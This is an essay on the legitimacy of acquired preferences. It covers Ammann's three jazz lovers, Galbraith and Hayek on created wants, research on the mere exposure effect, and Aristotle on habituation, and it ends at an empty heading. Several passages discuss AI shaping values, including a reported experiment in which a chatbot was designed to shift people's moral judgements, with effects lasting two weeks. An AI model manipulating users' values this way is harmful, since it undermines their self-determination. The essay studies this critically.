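# Cultivated tastes and education as legitimate ways of creating new preferences

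## What it means to create a preference, and why some ways seem acceptable

A preference is a disposition to choose or favour one thing over another, and includes wants, likings and tastes. People start life with few preferences and acquire the rest from parents, teachers, friends, advertisers and, more recently, software. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have studied how this happens and argued over when it is acceptable to create a want in someone else. Nearly everyone accepts a teacher bringing a pupil to enjoy poetry but objects to a cult bringing a recruit to adore its leader, even though both create a want and then supply what satisfies it.

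Nora Ammann, a researcher on artificial intelligence and human values, illustrates the difficulty with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz dull and has slept through part of a concert with a friend, but he suspects the music has something in it that he can't yet hear. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, struggles at first to pay attention, and ends up loving jazz as his friend does. Elsa also starts out indifferent. She joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz, and the cult uses coercive persuasion, including psychoactive drugs, until she loves jazz too. Finley has no view of jazz. A recommender system (software that picks which videos a person sees next) keeps showing Finley clips about the joys of jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

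All three now love jazz. Nobody would see Daniel's love of it as a problem, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she came to love it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, presented at a 2023 workshop, Ammann makes the wider argument that human values change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems have a growing power to affect them. On this view, a system can do wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones, as a feed might if it kept Daniel from ever hearing jazz.

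### What counts as a new preference

Many preferences that seem new result from new beliefs. A woman choosing between two lottery tickets doesn't care which she gets until she learns that the left-hand one has won. Her preference for that ticket is new, but it follows from her existing wish for money and the fact she has just learnt. A preference is basic when the person's other preferences, combined with her beliefs, don't explain it in this way.

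Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, shows the difference. It uses a number, called utility, to represent how much a person wants an outcome. It scores each option by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a man is deciding whether to spend the evening at a jazz club. A good band has a utility of 20 for him, a bad one −10 and staying at home 0, and he thinks the chance of a good band is 0.2. Going out scores 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4, so he stays in. Then a friend tells him that the club books better bands than he thought, and he raises the chance to 0.4. Going out now scores 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so he goes, even though his liking for jazz hasn't changed.

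If the chance instead stays at 0.2 but a good band comes to be worth 50 to him, the score is again 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−10) = 2, and he goes. Someone who saw only his ticket purchases could not tell the two histories apart, but he acquired a new taste only in the second, where the value he places on a good band rose from 20 to 50.

Information can also cause a basic change in preference without justifying it. A sociable man reads in a letter that someone he loved has died, and he loses his taste for parties. He has become a different sort of person without learning that parties are a poor means to something else he wanted.

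Acquiring a new skill, or a new means to an old end, also doesn't create a new basic preference. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes giving up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary, because refusing their cooking seemed to her a failure to be a good guest. She tried to enjoy the meat as well as eat it, so her appetites did change. But she already valued hospitality, and the new appetite served that value. Similarly, someone might learn more vocabulary to get through translation exercises faster, or take up jogging to have more energy. These people can see in advance what they stand to gain. Daniel can't see this clearly, if at all, and Callard calls work like his "aspiration."

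There is good reason to treat Daniel's love of jazz as a new preference, even though it too could be described as a new means to an old end, pleasure. Ammann answers this kind of objection by pointing out that one can always posit a deeper, fixed want behind any change: tasty food behind chocolate, pleasure behind tasty food. An account that fits every possible change can't be used to predict any particular one. Knowing that a man seeks pleasure doesn't help anyone guess whether he will take up jazz, or how. This doesn't prove that no fixed want lies underneath.

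Daniel has also come to value what he now likes. Callard adapts a four-part account of valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. To value a thing is to believe it is good, to be emotionally sensitive to it, to see it as giving one reasons to act, and to regard those three responses as warranted. Scheffler applied the last condition only to the emotions, and Callard extends it to the belief and the reasons. Believing a thing is good takes much less than valuing it. Callard's mother values opera, which would explain an expensive trip to the opera at Bayreuth. Callard merely believes that opera is valuable, so the same trip by her would mystify anyone who knew her.

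Robbie Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, doubts that valuing something requires believing that it is valuable. Kubala's example is Rafael, who thinks spectators of professional sport are mostly wasting their time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and feels a disappointment at Germany's defeat that seems to him entirely fitting. If someone asks him whether following football is worthwhile, he still says no. A defender of Scheffler could reply that Rafael values the buzz of the tournament and not football itself. Kubala would test this by seeing whether Rafael keeps watching football after the tournament, and expects that some people like him will. If so, feeling and habit can lead people to value something without their judging it worthwhile. Finley may be in this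 position, having become absorbed in jazz before asking whether it is worth the time.

### Judging the process and judging the result

A preference is cultivated when it is created by a process that people generally accept, such as teaching, practice or guided exposure, and manufactured when it is created by one they generally find objectionable, such as brainwashing or exploiting compulsion. These definitions don't explain why people accept some processes and object to others.

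Judging whether a new preference is good does not easily settle whether it was cultivated or manufactured, because the person's standards change along with the preference. Before his weeks of listening, Daniel would have called an evening of jazz a waste of time, and afterwards he would have said the opposite. He is not an obviously neutral judge at either point. Ammann therefore asks how the change came about, and borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. A preference change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever one thinks of the resulting preference, just as an election can be fair even if it puts a bad government in office. A father who terrifies his son into honesty has produced a good trait illegitimately. A change can also be legitimate when its result is foolish, as when a woman freely reasons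 her way into a misguided enthusiasm.

Ammann provisionally suggests that a process is acceptable when it is self-determined and the person can correct course by slowing, stopping or redirecting the change. Daniel chose to look for what his friend heard in jazz and could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult just as freely, but its methods then exploited her psychological make-up and took away her control over the change. Callard similarly distinguishes changing oneself from being changed. On her view, a change is a person's own work if the person makes it because she sees a reason to be in the changed condition.

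Finley fits neither description. Finley had no sense that jazz was worth pursuing, and the change came from passive exposure. The company behind the feed probably cared more about revenue than about broadening anyone's tastes, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to stop and reflect. Still, nobody drugged or coerced Finley. Ammann concludes that the case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and admits that self-determination can't fully explain what makes a change legitimate. The case is plausible. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran (2026), opens with the remark that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over one weekend, though it gives no data for this. Kanwal and Tran consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and they think the open question is how to govern it.

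Researchers already use a process test of this kind to classify real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control over their own beliefs and values when they use chatbots, includes rules for deciding whether the AI has distorted a user's values. Under these rules, a changed position alone doesn't count as distortion. If the user reflected on the AI's view, took it in thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values, the change counts as genuine moral learning. The requirement of reflection matters most, because Elsa, at the height of her devotion, would presumably also have said that jazz expressed who she really was.

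Judging preference changes by their process will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. For example, Ammann would count it as illegitimate to press a button that turned everyone on earth against war, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for each person it affected. Ammann accepts this drawback, arguing that giving up the standard risks much worse.

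### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that production creates

Economists had a version of this dispute long before anyone worried about video feeds. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the idea that a rich country must keep producing more because its people's wants remain as urgent as ever.

1. The case for producing more goods rests on the urgency of the wants that those goods satisfy.
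2. A want is urgent only if it is original with the person who has it. Above all, the process that satisfies the want must not also have created it.
3. In an affluent society production increasingly does create the wants it satisfies. It does so passively, when one household's purchases become its neighbour's wish, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
4. So the urgency of such wants can't justify producing the goods, and a rise in output no longer shows that people are better off.

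Galbraith supports the second premise by observing that nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. He argues that advertisers succeed only with people so far from physical want that they don't already know what they want. He supports the third premise with total spending on advertising, which a later edition of the book puts at about $110 billion in 1987, though he allows that not all of it went on creating wants.

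He also imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. There would be every reason to find him the goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

Galbraith grants that a want can have a bizarre or even immoral origin and still deserve satisfaction. His example is a man whose longing for silk shirts comes from demons outside him. So originality can't be what matters. The problem arises when the same activity both produces a want and satisfies it. Galbraith concludes only that welfare at a higher level of production "may be the same" as at a lower one, which leaves room for it to be greater.

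Friedrich Hayek, a free-market economist, replied in 1961 with a short essay that *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025) reprints. He accepts that society creates most wants, and goes further than Galbraith by suggesting that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he denies that such wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and schools try to give children a taste for literature, even employing producers of literature to do so. If wants mattered little whenever the things that satisfy them had created them, then music, painting and literature would all have little value.

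The example works against both versions of the second premise, since a taste for novels doesn't originate with the reader, and producing novels helps create the taste they satisfy. Galbraith could answer that he was talking about urgency, and that literature may be valuable without being urgent. But his conclusion is about welfare, and satisfying wants that aren't urgent can still add to welfare.

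Hayek also objects that no producer can "determine" what a particular person wants, because rival producers are trying to persuade that person too, and consumers learn far more from one another than from any one seller. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could deliberately determine wants. This concession matters more now that one system can hold a separate conversation with each person. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment with a control condition and two others, one designed to make people's moral judgements stricter and the other to make them more lenient. The chatbot shifted judgements in the intended direction, and the shifts persisted for 14 days. This is well short of determining what somebody wants, and Hayek never denied that persuasion works. But his argument relied on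 competing persuaders and the example of other people, and a private conversation with a chatbot contains neither.

Hayek's reply shows that a want can matter even though production created it. It doesn't show which created wants matter, so it doesn't help us distinguish between the three jazz lovers. On Galbraith's premises, Daniel's want has no better standing than Elsa's, because concerts and a friend's example created it. On Hayek's, a love of jazz may be worth satisfying in all three. That is right in a sense, because Elsa could leave the cult and enjoy jazz for the rest of her life, and the enjoyment would be good for her even though the cult wronged her in creating the taste. Whether satisfying the want is good for her is a separate question from whether anyone was entitled to create it that way. Hayek comes closest to addressing entitlement in his remark about determination, since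 a cult controls its members far more than a shirt manufacturer controls its customers.

### Four proposed tests

Writers on preference change have proposed four main tests for telling cultivation from manufacture:

- Consent: the person agreed to the change beforehand or, on some accounts, approves of it afterwards.
- Truthfulness: whoever brought the change about used accurate information and real reasons, without deception.
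- Reversibility: the person can undo the change, or at least could have stopped it while it was under way.
- Capability expansion: the change leaves the person able to do, understand or choose more things that are worthwhile.

Kanwal and Tran propose limits for AI systems that come close to this list. A system should change people's preferences only in ways they would endorse in retrospect. It should not add to the factual errors behind their preferences, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. The proposal differs most from the list on reversibility. It caps how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with what would have happened otherwise, but a slow change can still be permanent. The cap also depends a good deal on the comparison chosen. In education, they suggest, the comparison might be what a human tutor would have done, which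 would allow even a large change in a pupil if a tutor would have caused much the same one.

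## How people come to like what they first disliked: exposure, food, music and pictures

Daniel's first step towards loving jazz was to hear more of it. People tend to grow fonder of things they meet often, even when nobody rewards them or tells them anything about those things. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. It is the most heavily studied source of acquired tastes, which are likings for things that most people don't enjoy at first. But the effect is weaker than people often assume, and some acquired tastes need much more than repetition.

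### Repetition and liking

The American psychologist Robert Zajonc named the effect in 1968 and ran the first careful tests of it. He told 72 people that they were in a study about pronouncing foreign words. They saw made-up "Turkish" words on cards for about two seconds at a time, heard each word and repeated it. Some words came up once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Zajonc then said that the words were adjectives and asked people to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how bad or good each word's meaning was. He varied which words each person saw most often, so a word one person saw 25 times was new to someone else. All twelve words got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often.

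Words become easier to pronounce with practice, which might have explained the result. So Zajonc repeated the experiment with invented Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, and all but one of the characters were rated more favorably with repetition. In a third version, he showed people photographs of men's faces and asked how much they might like each man, and repetition raised the ratings for nine of the twelve faces.

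Liking rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from one exposure to two raised liking about as much as going from ten to twenty. One more exposure should therefore matter a lot for something new and hardly at all for something a person has already met a thousand times.

People who had never seen Zajonc's words, characters or faces rated them slightly below neutral, with averages of 2.56, 2.67 and 2.79 on a scale where 3 was neutral. That is closer to mild suspicion than to the disgust a child feels at a first olive. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell various odours over several sessions. People came to find the neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant, but the unpleasant ones became more familiar without being liked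 any better.

The effect is moderate. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis, which pooled some 200 experiments, found a correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Exposure therefore accounted for roughly 7 per cent (0.26 squared) of the variation in how much people liked things.

Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with repeated exposure and then falls. The simplest curve of this shape is *L* = *a* + *bn* − *cn*², where *L* is liking, *n* is the number of exposures and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. It peaks at *n* = *b*/(2*c*). If *b* were 0.06 and *c* were 0.001, liking would peak at the thirtieth exposure. The turning point varies, but *Headlines win elections* (2023), an experiment on voting, gives a rule of thumb from earlier research that about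 10 presentations reliably increase liking and that, for some materials, the effect reverses at 30 or more.

Montoya and colleagues found the downturn for pictures and other visual material but not for sounds. This fits some of the early research on music. Zajonc describes a 1924 study in which two psychologists played jazz and classical records to their students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, while their liking for the jazz didn't change. But these early studies were loosely controlled. The experimenter was often the students' teacher, who sometimes announced his preferences beforehand, and students called out their opinions in front of one another.

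### Why familiar things please

Zajonc's own explanation was that animals are wary of anything new because it might be dangerous. A young raven that meets an old bottle flies to a high perch and stares at it for hours before coming closer. Each harmless encounter weakens the fear and so increases liking. To test this, Zajonc showed people nonsense words and measured how well their skin conducted electricity, which increases with arousal. New words produced a marked response even late in the session, but the response to a word shrank with each repetition and levelled off after seven or eight. In *Mere Exposure* (2001) he recast the idea as a form of conditioning, often called learned safety, in which the absence of anything bad serves as the reward.

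According to the rival fluency account, the mind processes a thing more easily the second time, and people mistake the faint pleasure of that ease for a liking of the thing itself. Consistent with this, *When twice is better than once*, a study of younger and older adults, found that liking rose when other items came between the two showings of an item but not when the showings came back to back. One explanation is that people expect something they have just seen to be easy to take in, so they don't look for another reason for the ease.

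Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that neither account is enough, since both imply that liking depends on the absolute number of exposures. They separately varied how often people saw an item and how often they saw the items around it. When people had seen an item nine times, they liked it more if they had seen the items around it fewer than nine times. The absolute number had no significant effect in that experiment. On this view, repetition works largely by making one thing stand out from its competitors, which matters for anyone who controls a whole display, such as a shopkeeper or the designer of a music recommender.

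Psychologists also disagree about whether people need to notice what they are seeing for exposure to make them like it more. In a 1980 experiment, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular shapes for about a thousandth of a second. People later did no better than chance at picking out the shapes they had seen, yet they preferred those shapes about 60 per cent of the time. In *Exposure Is Not Enough* (2013), de Zilva, Vu and colleagues used a newer method of keeping images out of awareness, checked on every trial that it had worked, and found that exposure raised liking only for images people had consciously seen. The later experiment had the better check, and it is a reason to doubt stories about subliminal persuasion. But even if people need to notice a picture, they don't seem to need to notice that repetition is changing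 their opinion of it.

### Food

Food is a harder case than nonsense words, because children often begin with real dislike. In the 1980s, the developmental psychologist Leann Birch and her colleagues showed that the more often two-year-olds tasted an unfamiliar cheese or fruit, the more they came to prefer it. Children who only saw a new fruit repeatedly came to like how it looked, but they had to taste it before they liked the taste.

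Andrea Maier and colleagues (2007) asked 49 mothers to name a vegetable purée that their seven-month-old disliked so much that they would normally have stopped offering it. The mothers offered it again on alternate days, eight times in all, and gave carrot purée on the days between. The babies ate about 39 grams of the disliked purée the first time and about 174 grams the eighth, close to what they ate of the carrot. Nine months later, 63 per cent of the children were still eating the vegetable and liking it. The study had no comparison group of babies whose mothers stopped offering the food, so some of the children may have come to like it just because they were older.

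Jane Wardle and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned the parents of 156 children aged two to six to offer a daily taste of a disliked vegetable for 14 days, to receive nutritional advice, or to do nothing special. Only the children who tasted the vegetable daily improved on all three measures: how much they liked it, where they ranked it among other vegetables, and how much of it they ate. A systematic review by Maureen Spill and colleagues (2019) concluded that babies and toddlers will probably accept a fruit or vegetable better after tasting it once a day for eight to ten days or more.

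Repeated tasting does not lead every child to like a food. Samantha Caton and colleagues (2014) offered artichoke purée between five and ten times to 332 young children in Britain, France and Denmark. About 40 per cent ate more over the tastings. Another 21 per cent ate nearly all of it from the start, and 16 per cent ate hardly any even by the fifth tasting.

Tasting works on disliked vegetables, though sniffing did nothing for disliked smells. One likely reason is that a child who swallows a food learns more about it than that it is harmless. In flavour learning, people come to like a flavour because of what comes with it, such as sweetness or the comfort of a full stomach. In one experiment, students drank some unfamiliar teas with sugar and others without, and afterwards they preferred the teas they had drunk sweetened, even when these were served without sugar. Other people's example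 helps too. At lunch, Birch seated preschool children who didn't like a vegetable with classmates who did, and within four days many of those children were choosing it.

Hardly anyone enjoys their first bite of chilli, because its active ingredient, capsaicin, triggers the nerves that detect painful heat, but people can still come to like it. The psychologist Paul Rozin studied how people acquire the taste in a village in the Mexican highlands. Children there saw older relatives eating chilli at every meal and began to choose it themselves between the ages of about five and eight, without being rewarded for it. The village's dogs and pigs ate chilli in household scraps every day but did not come to prefer it, which suggests that exposure, safety and nourishment are not enough to create the preference.

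People who like chilli still feel the burn, and many of them like it best just below the point at which they couldn't bear it. Rozin and colleagues (2013), in *Glad to be sad*, call this "benign masochism", in which the body reacts as though it were under threat, the person knows that it isn't, and the mismatch becomes enjoyable. They include sad films, roller coasters and very bitter drinks in the same category. The explanation suits chilli well because it accounts for the animals, which presumably don't think of their own pain as harmless. It is harder to test directly, since the evidence that people enjoy mastering their bodies comes mostly from their own reports.

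### Pictures, and whether exposure tracks quality

Nobody minds much if a child comes to like carrots through repetition alone. Art is different, because people who admire a painting usually think they admire it for its merits.

The psychologist James Cutting (2003) looked for the exposure effect in the reputation of the French Impressionists. The painter Gustave Caillebotte collected his Impressionist friends' work and left it to the French state, so his choices ended up on museum walls and in books. Cutting paired Impressionist pictures of similar subjects and counted how often each had appeared in print. Adults tended to prefer the picture that had been reproduced more often, whether or not they recognised it. Young children, who had not spent years seeing these images, showed no such tendency.

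Editors may reproduce better pictures more often, so quality could explain both how often a picture appears and how much people like it. To test this, Cutting also showed students the rarer pictures repeatedly during a term of lectures, for a few seconds at a time and without comment. By the end, the students no longer preferred the famous ones. He concluded that mere exposure helps maintain the artistic canon.

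All of Cutting's pictures were by accomplished painters, however, so his students may have been discovering real merits that they had missed on a first look. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) therefore tested bad paintings, which people should also come to like if familiarity is the cause. They compared landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whose work one reviewer had called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics", with landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. Repeated viewing made students like the Kinkades less. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, they also came to like the Millais pictures more, and one of the researchers, Matthew Kieran, took this to suggest that quality still plays a part. The paper's own summary, which the magazine Improbable Research reprinted, includes only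 the claim about bad art.

The experiment shows that repetition does not improve people's opinion of everything. It is much less clear that it shows people were detecting quality. Meskin and colleagues had first tried other paintings they thought bad, but they came to like these and to find some of them smart or funny. They dropped those pictures from the experiment, reasoning that truly bad ones should have become less likeable. They may have been right to change their minds about the paintings, but this means they chose their examples of bad art partly by the pattern they set out to test.

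Boredom could also produce the result. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor theory in which viewers first come to like a picture more as they learn that it is harmless, then grow bored with it, sooner if the picture is simple. If Kinkade's cottages are easier to take in than Millais's landscapes, students would tire of them first. A defender of Kieran's view could answer that holding a viewer's interest is part of what makes a painting good. That is fair, but many complicated pictures are bad, and the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to them.

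Other studies of pictures are inconclusive. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (2015) reports an experiment in which 24 Viennese students saw portraits repeatedly and liked them no more afterwards, whether the portraits were easy or hard to take in. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) points out that results may depend on how researchers ask for ratings. Ratings tend to fall when people judge the same images repeatedly, and to rise when people first look at the images without judging them and rate them later.

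Growing to like a picture is weak evidence that the picture is good. A viewer who looks again may see more in it, but looking again can also increase liking when there is nothing more to see. The viewer can't easily tell which happened.

### A lottery for museum visits

Laboratory studies usually end with a rating, but Kisida, Greene and Bowen (2014), in *Creating Cultural Consumers*, measured whether exposure to art led schoolchildren to seek out more of it. The Crystal Bridges Museum of American Art opened in 2011 in Bentonville, Arkansas, in a region that had never had a major art museum, and offered free school tours. Groups representing 38,347 pupils applied, far more than it could take. The researchers paired similar groups and drew lots to decide which group in each pair toured straight away and which had to wait.

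The winners watched a five-minute video at school and then spent about half a day at the museum. They discussed four or five works in parties of 10 to 15 with a museum educator, who encouraged them to find their own interpretations. The researchers surveyed 10,912 pupils from both sets of groups, on average three weeks after the tours. Among those in grades 3 to 12, a tour raised interest in visiting art museums by 0.09 of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The estimated gain was 0.23 at schools where 90 per cent of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Interest in art more generally barely changed.

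The researchers also gave 5,791 pupils, some of whom had toured and others who were still waiting to, a coded coupon that admitted the whole family to a special exhibition. Pupils who had toured received 48.8 per cent of the coupons, but they and their families made up 57.8 per cent of the 658 people who used them. That is about 13 visitors per hundred coupons given to pupils who had toured, and about 9 per hundred for the others. This is the opposite of what one might have expected, since the pupils still waiting had more reason to be curious.

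This is better evidence than a rating, because going back to a museum takes a free afternoon and usually a willing parent. But more than half the returning visitors were adults, so the coupons partly measure parents' enthusiasm. Families also came together, yet the statistical test counted each visitor separately, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Kisida and colleagues saw no sign of the effect fading over eight weeks but could not rule out later fading. They also cite an arts programme for Dutch teenagers that had no significant effect on attitudes or attendance.

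The tour also gave the pupils more than mere exposure to the pictures. They talked about them, heard some of the history behind them and remembered a good deal of it afterwards. Kisida and colleagues can't tell whether the art, the building or the discussion made the difference. If it was the discussion, the pupils came to want more art partly because someone had helped them find reasons for wanting it.

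### A mechanism that works without reasons

Repetition works without such help, so anyone who can arrange it can use it. In a 1963 study that Zajonc reviewed, researchers showed women slides of nonsense syllables, some more often than others, and then offered them boxes of nylon stockings labeled with the syllables as brand names. The women tended to choose the brand they had seen more often. Simply Psychology describes a similar experiment with campaign posters for a fictitious candidate in a student election. Students who had seen the posters were more likely to vote for the candidate.

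A parent who serves spinach for the tenth time relies on much the same process as these experimenters. The child, like the shopper, can come to like something without being given a reason or finding one. The process would have worked just as well for a sugary cereal. Spinach is good for children, and most of them will later be glad to have a wider diet, but those facts concern the food and the parent's motives rather than how the process works.

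The same doubt applies to Daniel. Weeks of listening would probably have made him like jazz more even if there had been little in it to appreciate. He did choose to listen, and unlike Finley, he was trying to understand the music. But when he says that he now hears what his friend hears, he may partly be describing the ordinary pleasure of hearing something familiar.

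## Habituation into virtue: Aristotle's account and its paradox

Aristotle thought that people acquire good character through repetition too, but through repeated action rather than repeated exposure. In habituation, a person forms a character trait, including its feelings and desires, by repeatedly acting as someone with that trait would. On this view, an honest man both tells the truth and wants to tell it, and he acquired that desire through his upbringing.

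### Becoming just by doing just acts

In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates intellectual virtues such as wisdom, which come mostly from teaching, from moral virtues such as justice, courage and temperance (moderation in bodily pleasures), which come from habit. He argues that nobody has the moral virtues by nature, because training can't change what a thing does by nature. A stone naturally falls, and throwing it upwards ten thousand times won't train it to rise. But moral virtue isn't contrary to human nature either, since people are born able to acquire it, and they develop it through practice.

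People acquire virtues by practice, as they do crafts, whereas they have eyesight before they use it. They become builders by building, lyre-players by playing the lyre, and just people by doing just acts. How they practise matters, because playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones, which is why learners need teachers. In the same way, a man who often faces danger is practising a feeling as well as an action, and he may become brave or cowardly depending on whether he gets used to feeling confidence or fear.

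Aristotle then says that we can tell whether the training has worked by whether a person enjoys acting well. A man who gladly turns down more wine is temperate, while one who resents turning it down is not, even though both drink the same amount. Aristotle credits Plato with the view that a good education teaches the young to take pleasure and pain in the right things. Becoming virtuous therefore means acquiring new preferences, and a person who does the right thing against his own desires is not yet virtuous.

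### The puzzle and the comparison with grammar

In chapter 4, Aristotle raises an objection to his own account:

1. People become just by doing just acts.
2. Anyone who does just acts is already just, in the way that anyone who writes grammatically already knows grammar.
3. So people would have to be just before they could do the acts that make them just.

If only a just person could do just acts, nobody could begin to become just. Aristotle replies that someone can do just acts without already being just, and that the comparison with grammar doesn't show otherwise. A boy can write a correct sentence by luck or because somebody dictates it, but he knows grammar only when he writes the sentence from his own knowledge.

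Virtue requires more than a skill such as grammar or building does. A well-built house is good whatever the builder's motives were, but people act justly only if they know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. Aristotle thinks the knowledge counts for little and the other two conditions for everything, and that people come to meet those two by often doing just acts. A girl who divides a cake equally because her mother is watching has done a just act, but not as a just person would. Since she can do just acts before she is just, learning to be just by doing them isn't circular.

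*Aristotle and the necessity of habituation* (2021) instead reads the chapter as a defence of practice. If doing just acts were all it took to be just, dividing one cake fairly would be enough, and nobody would need to keep practising. Aristotle's answer also addresses this worry, since a firm character takes time to form.

His answer is incomplete, however. Repetition could easily explain why dividing cakes fairly becomes a habit, but it is harder to see how it could make the girl care about fairness for its own sake when she has been dividing them fairly to please her mother.

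### Pleasure, pain and shame

*Aristotle on learning to be good* (Burnyeat, 1980) is the most influential attempt to fill the gap, and it relies on pleasure. It starts from Aristotle's distinction between "the that", which the girl has when she knows that sharing is just, and "the because", which she has when she understands why. Her parents can tell her that sharing is just, but she takes it to heart only by sharing things and coming to enjoy it. Burnyeat compares this with skiing, which a person may believe is fun but must learn to do before finding out. On his reading, just acts are enjoyable in themselves, and people discover this through practice. Justice would then be an acquired taste, and the girl would be in much the same position as Daniel when he took his friend's word that there was something worthwhile in jazz.

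The philosopher Howard Curzer objects that learners mostly don't enjoy virtuous acts. Someone too fond of money finds it painful to give away the right amount. If a learner did enjoy a just act because it was just, she would already value justice, so the enjoyment can't be what taught her to value it. Curzer also thinks the comparison with skiing fails. Most people enjoy a sport once they are good at it, but plenty of people are able to repay their debts and still dislike doing so. Even good people find some virtuous acts unpleasant, and Aristotle admits this about courage, which can end in wounds or death.

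Curzer himself thinks people become virtuous mainly through pain. They first avoid wrongdoing because they fear punishment, and later because they would feel ashamed. They learn from shame which acts are wrong, and regret leads them to behave better, until good actions and eventually good feelings become habitual. Teaching comes last, to explain why those acts are right. This account fits many childhoods, but people mainly learn from pain what to avoid. A boy who gives up stealing because he can't bear the guilt hasn't yet come to like honesty, and Aristotle treated delight in acting well as the sign of virtue.

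Marta Jimenez offers a third answer in *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions* (2016) and a later book, *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* (2021). She argues that habituation can't create a love of what is noble, meaning fine or admirable, out of nothing. Learners must already act for the sake of the noble now and then, however imperfectly, and practice strengthens this motive. Jimenez thinks shame makes such actions possible, because children capable of shame want decent people to think well of them and want to deserve it. Her main evidence is Aristotle's discussion of citizen soldiers. He considers the courage of those who stand their ground out of shame closest to true courage, and he ranks them above those who do so because they fear punishment.

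A review of *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that Aristotle says nature gives people only the capacity for virtue, which is hard to reconcile with an inborn leaning towards it. The review adds that shame depends on the values of one's society, which may be bad. Singpurwalla (2022), also reviewing the book, accepts the inborn leaning but doubts that it comes from shame, since Aristotle says elsewhere that noble action gratifies a person's reason. Singpurwalla suggests that children first want to deserve praise, which leads them to think about what is really praiseworthy. As their reason develops, they come to value what is praiseworthy for its own sake and stop needing the praise.

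Singpurwalla's account is the most convincing of the four because it explains how the girl could move from wanting her mother's approval to caring about fairness. If she wants to deserve that approval and not just get it, she has to find out what fairness is, because a division that only looks fair won't be enough. Still, all four accounts are interpretations of Aristotle, not findings about children.

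### Music as training in pleasure

Plato and Aristotle both thought adults should begin to shape children's pleasures before the children could follow an argument, and both wanted to use music to do it. In Book II of Plato's *Laws*, an Athenian describes education as getting children to like and hate the right things before they can understand why, so that their feelings will agree with their reason when it develops. He considers a man who loves what is fine and hates what is ugly, but sings and dances less accurately, better educated than one who performs correctly but doesn't love what is fine.

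The Athenian compares this training to the care of the sick. Nurses put wholesome food into pleasant dishes and unwholesome food into nasty ones, so that patients learn to welcome the first and hate the second. The method is close to flavour learning, and a pleasant tune would make children fond of bad ideals as easily as good ones. Plato saw this danger, and his Athenian wants lawmakers to control what the poets write.

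In Book VIII of the *Politics*, Aristotle explains how a taste for music might affect conduct. He thinks rhythms and melodies contain likenesses of anger, gentleness, courage and other states of character. People used to enjoying a likeness are close to enjoying the real thing, just as someone who admires a portrait for the sitter's looks will also enjoy seeing the sitter. He says children should learn to play, because people who have never performed find it hard to judge performances, but should give it up when they are older. The *Notre Dame* review suggests that music could therefore produce the love of noble actions without help from shame. This may overstate music's effect, since many people are stirred by heroic tunes and never become brave.

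The Confucian philosopher Xunzi developed similar ideas in China in the third century BC. His essay on music plays on a written character that can mean either "music" or "joy". People can't do without joy, he argues, and they always express it in sound and movement. Without guidance this expression leads to disorder, so the ancient kings created odes and hymns to give it a good form. Ritual shapes other feelings in the same way. Mourning rites, for example, let people express their grief and set a time for mourning to end.

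Xunzi took a darker view of human nature than Aristotle, thinking it bad and comparing people to crooked wood that a craftsman must steam and press straight. Yet he expected successful learners to love what is right more than their eyes love beautiful colours. Hao, Feng and Wu (2024), in *Aristotle and Xunzi on Shame, Moral Education, and the Good Life*, a review of Jingyi Jenny Zhao's book of that name, emphasise that the two philosophers came from distinct traditions. The philosophers' agreement is therefore modest evidence that both had noticed something real about how children grow up.

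### Peters's paradox of moral education

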